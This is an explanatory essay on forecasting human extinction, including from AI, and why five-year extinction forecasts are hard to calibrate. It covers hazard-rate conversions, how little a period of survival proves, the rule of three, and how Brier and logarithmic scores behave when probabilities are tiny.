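# Time horizons in existential-risk forecasting: why five-year questions about extinction are hard to calibrate

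## What a five-year extinction question asks and what calibration means

Existential-risk forecasting means estimating the probability of events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Researchers collect these probabilities in surveys and tournaments, and scientists volunteer them in interviews and posts. A complete forecast includes an outcome, a probability and a date. The date largely determines whether anyone will ever be able to check the probability.

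Recent forecasts of the risk that AI wipes out humanity differ widely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance over the next ten years at more than 10%. He was backing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned with a public warning, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Six weeks later Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a summit of the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the ten-year chance was one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). But in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. Superforecasters are generalists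 who have predicted short-run questions very accurately in forecasting tournaments.

Turner's probability is more than 300,000 times the superforecasters'. Nobody can judge from a track record which is closer to the truth, because there is no set of earlier extinction forecasts to compare with what happened.

The forecasters were also answering different questions. The tournament question closes in 2030, while the decade Hubinger and Turner had in mind runs to autumn 2036, so more than half of it falls outside the tournament question. One person could hold both the low number for 2030 and the high one for 2036, but only by expecting the danger to rise from almost nothing to severe in about six years. The superforecasters also answered before the release of ChatGPT, so their 2022 median is no guide to what they would answer now. These differences in dates probably explain only part of the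 gap, but forecasts made at the same time about the same period would be needed to tell how much the forecasters really disagree.

### The outcome

Extinction means the end of the human species. Tournament organisers often set a threshold instead, such as fewer than a few thousand survivors, so that the question still resolves "yes" if a handful of people survive. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity without ending it. A common definition is the death of a tenth of all people within five years, around 800 million at today's population.

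Public discussion often groups these outcomes under the label "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI brings about some kind of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The distinction matters when comparing Turner's forecasts. In a September essay, he put the chance of an AI *takeover* at roughly one in three, without giving a date in that passage. A takeover might leave people alive, and an undated forecast covers far more than ten years, so this event is broader than the one he forecast in October and should be at least as probable. Giving both the same probability would make sense if he expects nearly every takeover to happen soon and kill everyone, or if one in three is his rough gauge of how bad things look. EconoTimes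 reports that he described the October figure as an intuitive judgment with no formal model behind it, which fits the second explanation a little better.

Survey wording can have the same ambiguity. The organisers of a 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses the same wording to question AI models. The question has no date, and a "yes" covers both extinction and survival without control over the future. A respondent who answers 10% might put nearly all of that on disempowerment, or nearly all on extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats literal extinction and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, and a forecaster who wants a checkable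 answer has to separate them too.

"Catastrophe" can also mean something far smaller than either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pooled the judgments of over 200 experts. The panel put the probability of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. This five-year figure is much like Hubinger's, but the examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths (a million is about one person in eight thousand) or more than $100 billion in losses.

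When the threshold for harm is lowered further, superforecasters can even give higher probabilities than experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which forecasters estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Superforecasters can therefore think serious harm from AI is likely. In 2022, they disagreed with the most worried researchers about how likely serious harm was to lead to extinction.

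### The window

The window is the period that a forecasting question covers, and the question is settled yes or no when it ends. The window can easily change when people repeat a forecast. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which leaves about four years. Hubinger said he was correct and then gave a figure for "the next decade", which is ten years. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger accurately but a few lines later restated his estimate as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". Such shifts are normal in ordinary speech, but they change the forecast, since humanity's survival into 2031 would settle a question about 2030 and leave one about 2036 open.

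Other well-known estimates have looser dates or none. Fortune (2026) gives the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20% within three decades, while Axios gives the same range with no period. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two more. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time horizon in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if no regulation or coordinated slowdown comes first. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", which does not specify a date for checking the forecast.

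Williams's condition makes his forecast even harder to check. If governments regulate AI in 2027 and humanity is alive in 2029, it will have been neither right nor wrong, because the situation it described never arose. Unconditional warnings have a milder version of this problem. Turner said of the danger that "it depends on what we do next", and urged the leading companies to slow their largest training runs. If they listen and the slowdown works, his one-in-three estimate will look like a false alarm.

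A five-year forecast also can't be worked out from a ten-year one alone. If the danger were the same every year, Turner's one in three over ten years would come to about 18% over the first five, and a flat 10% over ten years to about 5%. But many people who worry about AI expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's, which would put most of the risk late in the ten years. Someone could hold Hubinger's view and still put the risk over the next five years at 1%.

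*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey that November whose headline result was that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. This result indicates the mood of the field but is not a forecast, because one researcher might want a slowdown over a 1% risk this century and another over a 30% risk by 2030, and both would give the same answer.

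### Calibration

Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities agree with how often the events happen. Of all the things they call 10% likely, about 10% should come true. To check this, one gathers a person's past forecasts, sorts them by the probability given, and counts the events in each group. Here is the result for an invented forecaster whose 310 questions have all come due:

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Observed share |
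|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| 50% | 60 | 31 | 52% |
| 80% | 50 | 41 | 82% |

The forecaster looks well calibrated in the 10% row. Perfect agreement would have been ten events, but chance could easily produce nine, or even seven or thirteen. The 1% row is harder to interpret. Three events happened where one was expected, so this forecaster may underestimate unlikely events by a factor of three. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also see three or more events in such a row about 8% of the time, so a hundred forecasts are too few to tell. The problem is much worse at lower probabilities. A row of one-in-a-million forecasts would need about a million entries before we should expect even one event.

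Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single one. If someone gives one event a 10% chance, the observed share will be either 0% or 100%, never 10%. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. So a quiet 2036 would not refute Hubinger. Extinction in 2029 would not strictly refute the superforecasters either, since they gave it a one-in-a-million chance, though it would be strong evidence against their number. Statements that don't give a specific probability cannot be placed in the table. Asked for the odds, Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim told Fortune "It's not zero" and called anything beyond that a guess. "Not zero" is consistent with both Turner's view and the superforecasters', so it fits no row.

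A hundred forecasts test calibration well only when they concern many separate events, only some of which happen. Collecting more people's estimates of AI extinction does not meet this condition, because every estimate concerns the same event. If a hundred researchers each give extinction by 2036 a 10% chance, the observed frequency will be either 0% or 100%.

The remaining option is to judge forecasters by their record on other questions. Superforecasters built theirs on matters such as elections and conflicts, mostly over windows of a year or so. Good calibration on those questions is some reason to trust their judgment in general, but it is much weaker evidence about their one-in-a-million forecasts, because the questions hardly ever called for probabilities that low. Domain experts, who specialize in a particular source of risk, know more about AI but do not have a better record. Shendruk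 quotes a warning from researchers who surveyed thousands of AI specialists and saw signs that "these experts are not accurate forecasters" across the range of questions in the survey.

In many fields a forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. An insurer pricing a flight has a century of flights to count. For extinction the count is zero. People disagree about what, if anything, follows from that, and some critics argue that the probabilities are too baseless to use. A base rate can also make calibration too easy. In a city where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who says "10%" every morning will be perfectly calibrated but won't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A good forecaster must be calibrated and also give higher probabilities of rain before wet days than before dry ones.

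### Short windows, long windows and the missing "yes"

The best questions for testing extinction forecasts would resolve soon and have a fair chance of going either way. A five-year question resolves while the forecasters are still around to learn from it, but most of them give extinction such a low probability that nearly everyone expects survival. The probability rises over longer periods. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, nearly four thousand times their figure for 2030. By 2100, however, most of those forecasters will have died, and the decisions their forecasts might have informed will be decades old.

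The dilemma is less severe for people who think the danger is both large and near. Turner puts the probability of extinction by 2036 at one in three, though he too thinks survival is more likely.

Whatever the time window, an extinction question can be scored only if the answer is "no", because a "yes" leaves nobody to score it. If the question defines extinction as fewer than a few thousand survivors, those survivors could in principle score a "yes", but they are unlikely to do so. Every extinction forecast that anyone grades will therefore be one where humanity survived, and the forecaster who gave the lowest probability will always score best, whether the true risk was one in a million or one in three.

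Shendruk correctly remarks that religions have been predicting the end for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. This record can't show whether the world was never in danger or was lucky, because anyone alive to read a list of past predictions will find that every one failed. Forecasts of global catastrophes can be checked even when the event happens. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, some survivors could go back to the old forecasts and see who had given it a serious chance.

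## How little a quiet five years can show

If humanity is alive in 2031, people who gave extinction a low probability will look more accurate than people who gave it a high one. How much that result should count depends only on the probabilities the two sides gave, so we can calculate it now. But the forecasts have to cover the same five years, and most well-known forecasts cover a decade or a century.

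### Converting between periods

The simplest conversion assumes that the danger is the same every year. The hazard rate, h, is the probability that extinction happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − h, and through t years with probability 1 − h multiplied by itself t times. The probability of extinction within t years is what remains:

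P(t) = 1 − (1 − h)^t

The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* put the chance of "existential catastrophe" in the next century at one in six, as *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) recounts. His figure for extinction alone would be lower. Five years is a twentieth of a century, so the chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe is the twentieth root of five sixths, or 0.991, and the risk is about 0.9%. If the risk were 10% per decade, the chance of getting through five years would be the square root of 0.9, or 0.949, and the risk would be about 5.1%.

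Medical researchers use the same formula to compare studies that followed patients for different lengths of time. *Progressive health states and transition probabilities in pediatric dental caries*, a review of research on tooth decay in children, lists its assumptions: the hazard is constant, events are independent, and the past doesn't affect what happens next. Asteroid strikes nearly meet these conditions, since the number of large rocks crossing Earth's orbit hardly changes from decade to decade.

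Even when the true hazard is constant, a forecaster who doesn't know its size should not apply the formula to their best guess. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero, so that their estimate for the coming year is 1%. A flat 1% would give a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century, but their view implies 43%, because each quiet year makes the zero-risk possibility more likely. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* makes the same point about nuclear war. A fixed yearly risk of 5% gives a 99.4% chance of war within a century, but if the forecaster starts at 5% and lowers that estimate after each year of peace, the chance is 83%. With what the post calls more realistic inputs, the chance falls from 76% to 57%.

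Statisticians know this as a mixing effect. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes a case where it made real data hard to interpret. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that AI systems fail at a constant rate as they work through a long task. He later concluded that the failure rate declines over the course of a task. But the overall rate would also decline if each task had its own constant rate, because the systems tend to fail early on hard tasks, leaving mostly easy ones. In the same way, a forecaster's estimate of the yearly danger can fall during a long peace even if the world has become no safer.

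Uncertainty about the underlying risk only slightly changes the result of converting a long forecast to a short one. If Ord's one-in-six risk per century were an even mixture of no risk and a one-in-three risk, the risk over the next five years would be 1.0% instead of 0.9%.

### When the danger depends on an invention

A constant rate is a much worse assumption when the danger comes from a technology that may or may not arrive. A commenter on the nuclear war post objected to extrapolating Ord's one-in-six estimate for this reason, since most of that risk comes from AI. Asteroid risk builds up with every year of exposure, whereas an AI that could overpower humanity poses no risk until somebody builds it, after which the risk could be severe.

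Forecasters seem to allow for this when they can spread their probability over the years. *Forecasting thread existential risk* (2020) averaged its participants' predictions and got a 19.3% chance of existential catastrophe before 2120, with the highest probability in 2040. Under a constant hazard, the first year would have had the highest probability, because humanity has to survive the earlier years to be at risk in a later one.

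For a technology that does not exist yet, a better calculation is:

P(extinction in the window) = P(arrival in the window) × P(extinction in the window, given arrival)

A forecaster might think a dangerous AI has a 5% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance within ten. They might also think such a system would have a 20% chance of killing everyone and, if it did, would do so within months of arriving.

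| | Next five years | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the technology arrives | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of extinction in the window, given arrival | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of extinction | 1% | 10% |
| Constant-rate conversion of the ten-year figure | 5.1% | 10% |

Here the constant-rate formula overstates the five-year risk by a factor of five. Extrapolating from the 1% five-year risk with the same formula would give a ten-year risk of 2%, a fifth of what the forecaster believes.

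The second factor also covers only extinction within the window. Someone might think the technology has a 20% chance of arriving by 2031 and, if it arrives, a 25% chance of eventually killing everyone, but expect extinction to take years. If only a fifth of that 25% falls within the window, the five-year risk is 20% × 5%, which is again 1%.

The danger could also grow gradually after transformative AI arrives. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models economic growth under such AI, includes a scenario in which the extinction hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows at a steady rate, the hazard rises by the same amount each year. If the hazard started from zero and added up to a 10% risk over a decade, the risk would be 2.6% in the first five years and, if humanity survived those, 7.6% in the next five.

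If the risk of extinction over a decade is 10% and the rate is constant, the risk in the first five years is 5.1%. If most of the danger comes late, the risk in those years is lower, and we will learn even less from surviving them.

### How far survival should move opinion

Suppose one view gives extinction in the next five years a probability of p and a rival view gives it q. The first view then gives survival a probability of 1 − p, and the second 1 − q. The likelihood ratio says how much more probable an observation is on one view than on the other. For survival it is:

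(1 − p) / (1 − q)

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, multiplies the odds between the two views by this ratio. Take p as 5.1% and q as one in a million, the superforecasters' 2022 median for extinction from AI by 2030. The ratio is 0.949 divided by 0.999999, or about 0.949. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely had odds of 1 to 1 and now has odds of 0.949 to 1, so their probability for the higher view has fallen from 50% to 48.7%.

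Their practical conclusions would hardly change either. Averaging the two views gave them a 2.57% risk of extinction before the quiet five years, and would give 2.50% afterwards if both sides repeated their numbers for the next five years.

Five quiet years would be only weak evidence against even Alex Turner's forecast of about 18% over five years at a constant rate. Compared with the same rival, the probability that his forecast is right would fall from 50% to 45%. After the full ten years, it would fall to 40%.

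The exact value of the lower forecast barely affects the ratio. If it had been one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the ratio would have been 0.950 instead of 0.949. So survival is weak evidence against high forecasts and nearly useless for choosing between low ones, even when they differ by a factor of a thousand.

Extinction would be far stronger evidence, favouring the 5.1% view over the one-in-a-million view by about 51,000 to 1, but nobody would be left to use it. Statisticians face a milder form of this problem with any rare event, because most of the information is in the events themselves. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) simulated tests for whether a rare outcome is linked to another variable. When the number of events stayed fixed, adding uneventful cases did not help, and two of the tests still detected a real link only 50% to 60% of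 the time. With 500 events, every test detected it every time. Extinction forecasters have no events to study, so they can only add uneventful cases.

The evidence from quiet years also depends on whether anyone built a dangerous AI during them. If nobody has built one by 2031, survival is no evidence about whether such a system would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. If somebody has built one and humanity is still alive after the dangerous months, a person who started out 50% confident in the 20% view should lower that to 44%, because survival had a probability of 80% on that view. That one survival would provide as much evidence as about 22 quiet windows in which nobody knew whether the technology had arrived and the forecaster had given its arrival a 5% chance each time.

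### How many quiet windows it takes

A common standard for strong evidence is 20 to 1, which would lower someone's confidence in the higher view from 50% to about 5%. In the table, the rival view gives extinction a probability near zero. If the windows are independent and the higher view gives extinction the same probability p in each, n quiet windows multiply the odds of the higher view being right by (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 1/20 gives n = ln 20 / −ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. Because ln 20 is about 3, n is about 3/p when p is small.

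| Risk claimed for each five-year window | Belief in that view after one quiet window, starting from 50% | Quiet windows needed for 20 to 1 | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 45% | 15 | 75 |
| 5.1% | 48.7% | 57 | 285 |
| 1% | 49.7% | 300 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 49.97% | 3,000 | 15,000 |

Shorter windows would not produce evidence any faster. If the hazard is constant, the amount of evidence depends on the total time humanity has been exposed to the danger. Monthly questions would replace the 57 five-year windows in the second row with about 3,400 one-month windows, which would still take about 285 years to settle.

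Doctors call the same arithmetic the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a fatal accident can't rule out a risk of 3%.

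The rule holds for more than 30 trials, but a five-year window is only one. For one trial, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 95%. By the surgeons' standard, humanity's survival to 2031 would therefore rule out only forecasts that put the probability of extinction above 95%.

An upper limit is the highest risk consistent with the record, not an estimate of the risk. After 100 safe operations the limit is roughly 3%, but the true risk may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in decisions to be cautious may backfire, and recommends using all the available information instead. For extinction, this means arguing about which information is relevant, and a period without a catastrophe doesn't settle that.

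Finding out which forecaster is better often takes a long time, even in fields where both outcomes happen regularly. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) imagined a forecaster who knows that the favourite's true chance is 89% and a rival who always says 85%. The better forecaster would need 2,588 years of elections to have a 95% chance of being ahead. A forecaster who picks the right winner three times in four would need 96 years against a pundit who tosses a coin. Sports tournaments allow quicker comparisons because they have more matches. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) calculated that over 100 even-odds questions, someone whose probabilities are off by ten points still has a 16% chance of beating a rival who knows the true ones. Over 400 questions, that chance falls to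 2%.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider two forecasters who put the risk from AI at 1% and at one in a million. The first might have the better record on everyday questions and still greatly exaggerate rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating such dangers is "simply empirically undetectable". That seems a little too strong. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happened, anyone who looked at those forecasts separately from the everyday ones would have good reason to think 1% was too high. But 300 five-year questions about extinction, asked one after another, would take 1,500 years. Other rare events could supply the 300, but readers would then have to believe that skill at forecasting those events carries over to extinction.

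### Many forecasts of one outcome

A thousand forecasts of extinction by 2031 all concern one event, so a large survey doesn't shorten the wait for evidence. A quiet five years would count against the 5.1% view at odds of only 1.05 to 1, the same as for a single forecaster. Someone who treated the forecasts as a thousand separate trials would wrongly calculate odds of about 10^23 to 1.

Grimmer and his co-authors give a formula that covers this and less extreme cases. They wanted to know whether the 50 state results in a presidential election could stand in for 50 elections. Suppose a method forecasts N states in each of T elections. Let σ² be the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, and ρ the correlation between results in the same election. The variance of the method's measured accuracy is then:

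σ²(1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ²ρ / T

Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, which only more elections can reduce. If the correlation is 0.5, fifty states provide about as much information as two independent results. A thousand people who make the same forecast about the same event are all right or all wrong together, so the correlation is 1, the first term is zero, and the number of people drops out of the formula. A survey can still show how much opinion varies, and averaging may cancel out some individual mistakes, but neither provides a better test of the forecasts.

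Asking separately about several causes of extinction over the same five years adds little evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% each to nuclear war, engineered disease, AI and two other causes, and treats them as independent. The chance of surviving all five is 0.99^5, or about 0.951, so the forecast for a single question about extinction from any of them would be 4.9%. Five "no" answers are therefore exactly as much evidence against the forecaster's overall view as one "no" to the broader question.

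Five 1% forecasts, each for a different disaster, provide less evidence about a forecaster's accuracy if the causes are connected. A war between great powers could lead to the use of nuclear and biological weapons and push governments into deploying AI they don't understand, while five peaceful years would lower all these risks together. If all five disasters would happen together or not at all, the chance of survival is 99%, and five quiet years provide no more evidence than they would for a single 1% forecast.

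People who test AI systems as forecasters have the same difficulty with ordinary questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that questions about the same period are correlated, so a good score may rest on a few lucky guesses. An event such as the COVID-19 pandemic affects nearly every question about the real world. They recommend testing forecasters on several periods that do not overlap, and varying both the forecast date and the resolution date.

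Treating causes separately can also inflate the upper limit on the total risk. After 300 quiet windows, the rule of three would put a limit of 1% on each of five causes, which adds up to 5%. But the same windows contained no extinction from any cause, so the limit for the total is also 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits makes the result even more pessimistic.

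### Asking again every five years

Forecasters can keep asking five-year questions about periods that don't overlap, as Paleka and colleagues advise, and the evidence should slowly build up.

The reply has some support in the theory of calibration. Dawid (2018) explains in *On Individual Risk* that a calibration test does not need repeated trials under identical conditions. The probabilities can differ from one forecast to the next, and so can the kinds of event. So a test isn't ruled out if a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance in one window, 5% in the next and 2% in the one after.

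But the test needs a long sequence of forecasts, and a person who forecasts extinction for forty years covers only eight five-year windows. If they say 5.1% every time and nothing happens, someone who initially gave the forecaster's view a 50% chance of being right should end at about 40%. Even if the forecaster is exactly right about the danger, there is a 66% chance that no extinction occurs in any of the eight windows, and their record will then look the same as an alarmist's.

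A longer sequence would need many generations of forecasters, and the danger would change along the way. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) reassessed the risks in his book after "about five years of changes to the risk landscape", or roughly one window. He thought the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine and that some other risks had fallen. The danger the world survived before his lecture was different from the danger it faced afterwards.

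This undermines the count of 57 windows, which assumed a 5.1% risk in every window under the higher view. A quiet window is evidence only to the extent that the two views gave it different probabilities beforehand. Hardly anyone who fears AI thinks it could have killed everybody in the 1990s, so the worried and the unworried assign the same probability to surviving that decade. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and those quiet years count against neither side.

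Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% for 2021 to 2026, 5% for the next five years and 15% for the five after that. If all three windows pass without extinction, a person who started out 50% confident in the forecaster should fall to 45%, with about three quarters of the evidence coming from the last window. The average forecast was 6.7% per window, which doesn't match the forecast for any of them.

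The changing hazard also limits what a very long record could show. Three hundred quiet five-year windows would put an upper limit of about 1% on the average risk per window over those 1,500 years. We would still know little about the risk in the next window if someone had just built a new technology. Grimmer and colleagues make a similar point about elections. Their waiting times of decades to millennia come from simulations in which every election is held under the same conditions, and they expect changes in real conditions to make the wait much longer.

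## Scoring rules, bets and markets when the probability is near zero

Forecasting tournaments grade people with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. No forecaster will live long enough to learn from the scores who was right about extinction. A scoring rule could still give people a reason to think hard about tiny probabilities and report them honestly, depending on the formula and on who will be alive to collect the reward.

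### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Some authors double these numbers, which doesn't affect the ranking of forecasters. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the minus sign is dropped, lower is again better, and the same forecast scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it stays dry.

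Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If the true probability is p* and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier penalty is:

(p − p*)² + p*(1 − p*)

The part p*(1 − p*) comes from chance, and nobody can avoid it. The part (p − p*)² is the cost of getting the probability wrong. For the logarithmic score, the cost of getting it wrong is:

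p* ln(p*/p) + (1 − p*) ln((1 − p*)/(1 − p))

These formulas give very different incentives near zero:

| True probability | Stated probability | Expected Brier cost | Expected logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.000004 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.000001 | infinite |

Forecasting 0.01% when the true risk is 0.1% carries an expected Brier penalty about 12,000 times smaller than forecasting 60% for a fair coin toss. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is about 15 times smaller. If the risk were extinction, the same error would leave out about seven million expected deaths. A forecaster who cares only about their Brier score should therefore ignore the difference between 0.1% and 0.01% and work on the questions near 50%.

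The Brier score also favours a forecast of zero over a moderate overestimate. If the true risk is 0.1%, someone who says the event is impossible has a better expected score than someone who says 0.3%. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* that zero beats any forecast more than twice the true probability. They suggest the logarithmic score for alarm systems, where overconfidence may lead to deaths.

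Another advantage of logarithmic scores is that the difference between two people's scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. After five years without extinction, someone who gave it a 5.1% chance will score 0.052 lower than someone who gave it one in a million, because the likelihood ratio is 0.949 and its natural logarithm is −0.052.

The drawback of the logarithmic rule is its infinite penalty for a forecast of zero that proves wrong. One such mistake outweighs any number of good forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that "log-scored forecasters never recover". Even a forecast of one in a million brings a penalty of 13.8 if the event happens, which is as much as the expected extra penalty for saying 60% instead of 50% on nearly 700 fair coin tosses. An organiser could refuse any forecast below, say, 0.1%, but then forecasters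 who believe the probability is one in a million couldn't report it. Karger and colleagues still recommend the logarithmic rule for tournaments on existential risk, because it gives forecasters a reason to think about small probabilities.

### How often the better forecast wins

A proper scoring rule favours the true probability on average, but a particular set of results can fail to show which of two forecasters is better. Serafini and colleagues calculated how often this happens with rare earthquakes. They imagined a region of 10,000 cells, all with the same small chance of an earthquake, and two forecasters. One gives a probability of 0.1% for every cell, and the other gives a third of that. They judged one forecaster better only if the confidence interval for the expected difference in scores excluded zero.

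When the true probability was 0.1%, the forecaster who gave that figure won 21% of the time under the Brier score and 30% under the logarithmic score. When the lower forecast was correct, the forecaster who gave it won about 15% of the time under either score. The wrong forecaster almost never won, so nearly all the other contests ended without a winner.

With ten thousand cells, one forecaster expects only ten to have an earthquake and the other expects about three. Under the Brier score, any count from two to twelve is too ambiguous to decide between them. Serafini and colleagues tried between 2,000 and 20,000 cells, and larger numbers generally made a decision more likely. By the same test, the forecaster who correctly says 0.1% would need about 40,000 cells to have a four-in-five chance of winning under the logarithmic score, and nearly 60,000 under the Brier score. If each cell were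 a five-year window on extinction, 40,000 of them would take 200,000 years.

Further simulations used 8,993 cells covering Italy, with probabilities from an actual five-year forecast, because real cells don't all have the same probability. The usual approximate 95% confidence intervals worked tolerably for the logarithmic score but were sometimes too narrow and sometimes too wide for the Brier score.

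Serafini and colleagues mainly criticised the parimutuel gambling score, which earthquake researchers had used to rank forecasts. As in a betting pool, each forecaster's reward depends on how their probability compares with the average of everyone's. With three or more forecasters, the score isn't proper. If the true risk is 0.1% and a large field of forecasters averages 0.5%, reporting zero earns an expected reward 25% higher than reporting 0.1%. One of the paper's simulated contests compared each forecast with a reference five times too high. The correct forecast of 0.1% almost never won, while a forecast of a third of that won 33% of the time. A contest about extinction would have the same bias towards low numbers if it graded people against a crowd that overestimated the risk.

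### What scores can't reveal about extremes

A forecaster can also give probabilities for every possible death toll, instead of answering a yes-or-no question about a single threshold. The probabilities of the largest tolls make up the tail of the forecast. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) explains that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail.

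Suppose two forecasters agree about every pandemic that kills fewer than 100 million people. One thinks that larger pandemics would rarely go far beyond that number, and the other thinks that they could kill billions. If these larger pandemics are very rare, the forecasters' expected scores will be almost identical. Raising the death toll at which they start to disagree can make the difference as small as one likes. Scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes have the same limitation, and Allen and colleagues prove that using several scores together doesn't remove it.

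They propose checking the tail directly, and call a forecast tail calibrated if it passes two tests as the threshold rises. The first, for occurrence, is that outcomes exceed the threshold as often as forecast. The second, for severity, is that the amounts by which they exceed it also match the forecast. For example, a tenth of the outcomes above the threshold should reach the level that the forecaster expected only a tenth of them to reach.

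A forecaster can pass either test and fail the other. One might be right about how often extreme outcomes happen overall but give the gravest warnings at the wrong times, so that the extremes turn out far worse than expected. Another might describe the severity of disasters perfectly but overstate their frequency a hundredfold.

Allen and colleagues tried their method on forecasts of European rainfall, which includes many heavy downpours. The severity test needs extreme cases like these, and there have been very few global catastrophes. Extinction also fits the definition of tail calibration poorly. In the setting they study, a tail-calibrated forecast can't assign positive probability to the highest possible outcome, which rules out a forecast that gives a 1% chance that everyone dies.

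### The dispute over underestimates

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, thinks scoring yes-or-no forecasts is a mistake. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) distinguished predicting whether an event will happen from estimating how much harm it will do. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) applied the distinction to COVID-19 in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. Pandemic deaths are fat-tailed, meaning a few enormous outbreaks account for most of the total. In their view, the Brier score suits yes-or-no questions but is useless for managing such risks, and superforecasting is a "masquerade". Where a spreading threat could endanger everyone, they wanted "evidence of no harm" before anyone relaxed.

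Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments were not designed to measure extreme risks. The US intelligence community wanted better answers to short-run questions, and the question writers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues conceded that their methods may help less as events become rarer. But they argued that precaution also depends on probabilities, because without them any frightening story could block any technology.

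A hypothetical example based on earlier results shows the trade-off between catching threats and avoiding false alarms. To catch half of the real threats, superforecasters would raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases and ordinary forecasters in 31%. To catch 99% of the threats, the false-alarm rates would be 90% and 96%. In this example, forecasting skill makes much less difference when the goal is to catch nearly every threat.

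Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered with a formula. Let P(K) be the probability that harm exceeds a threshold K. The expected harm from outcomes above the threshold is:

K × P(K) + the integral of P(x) for all x above K

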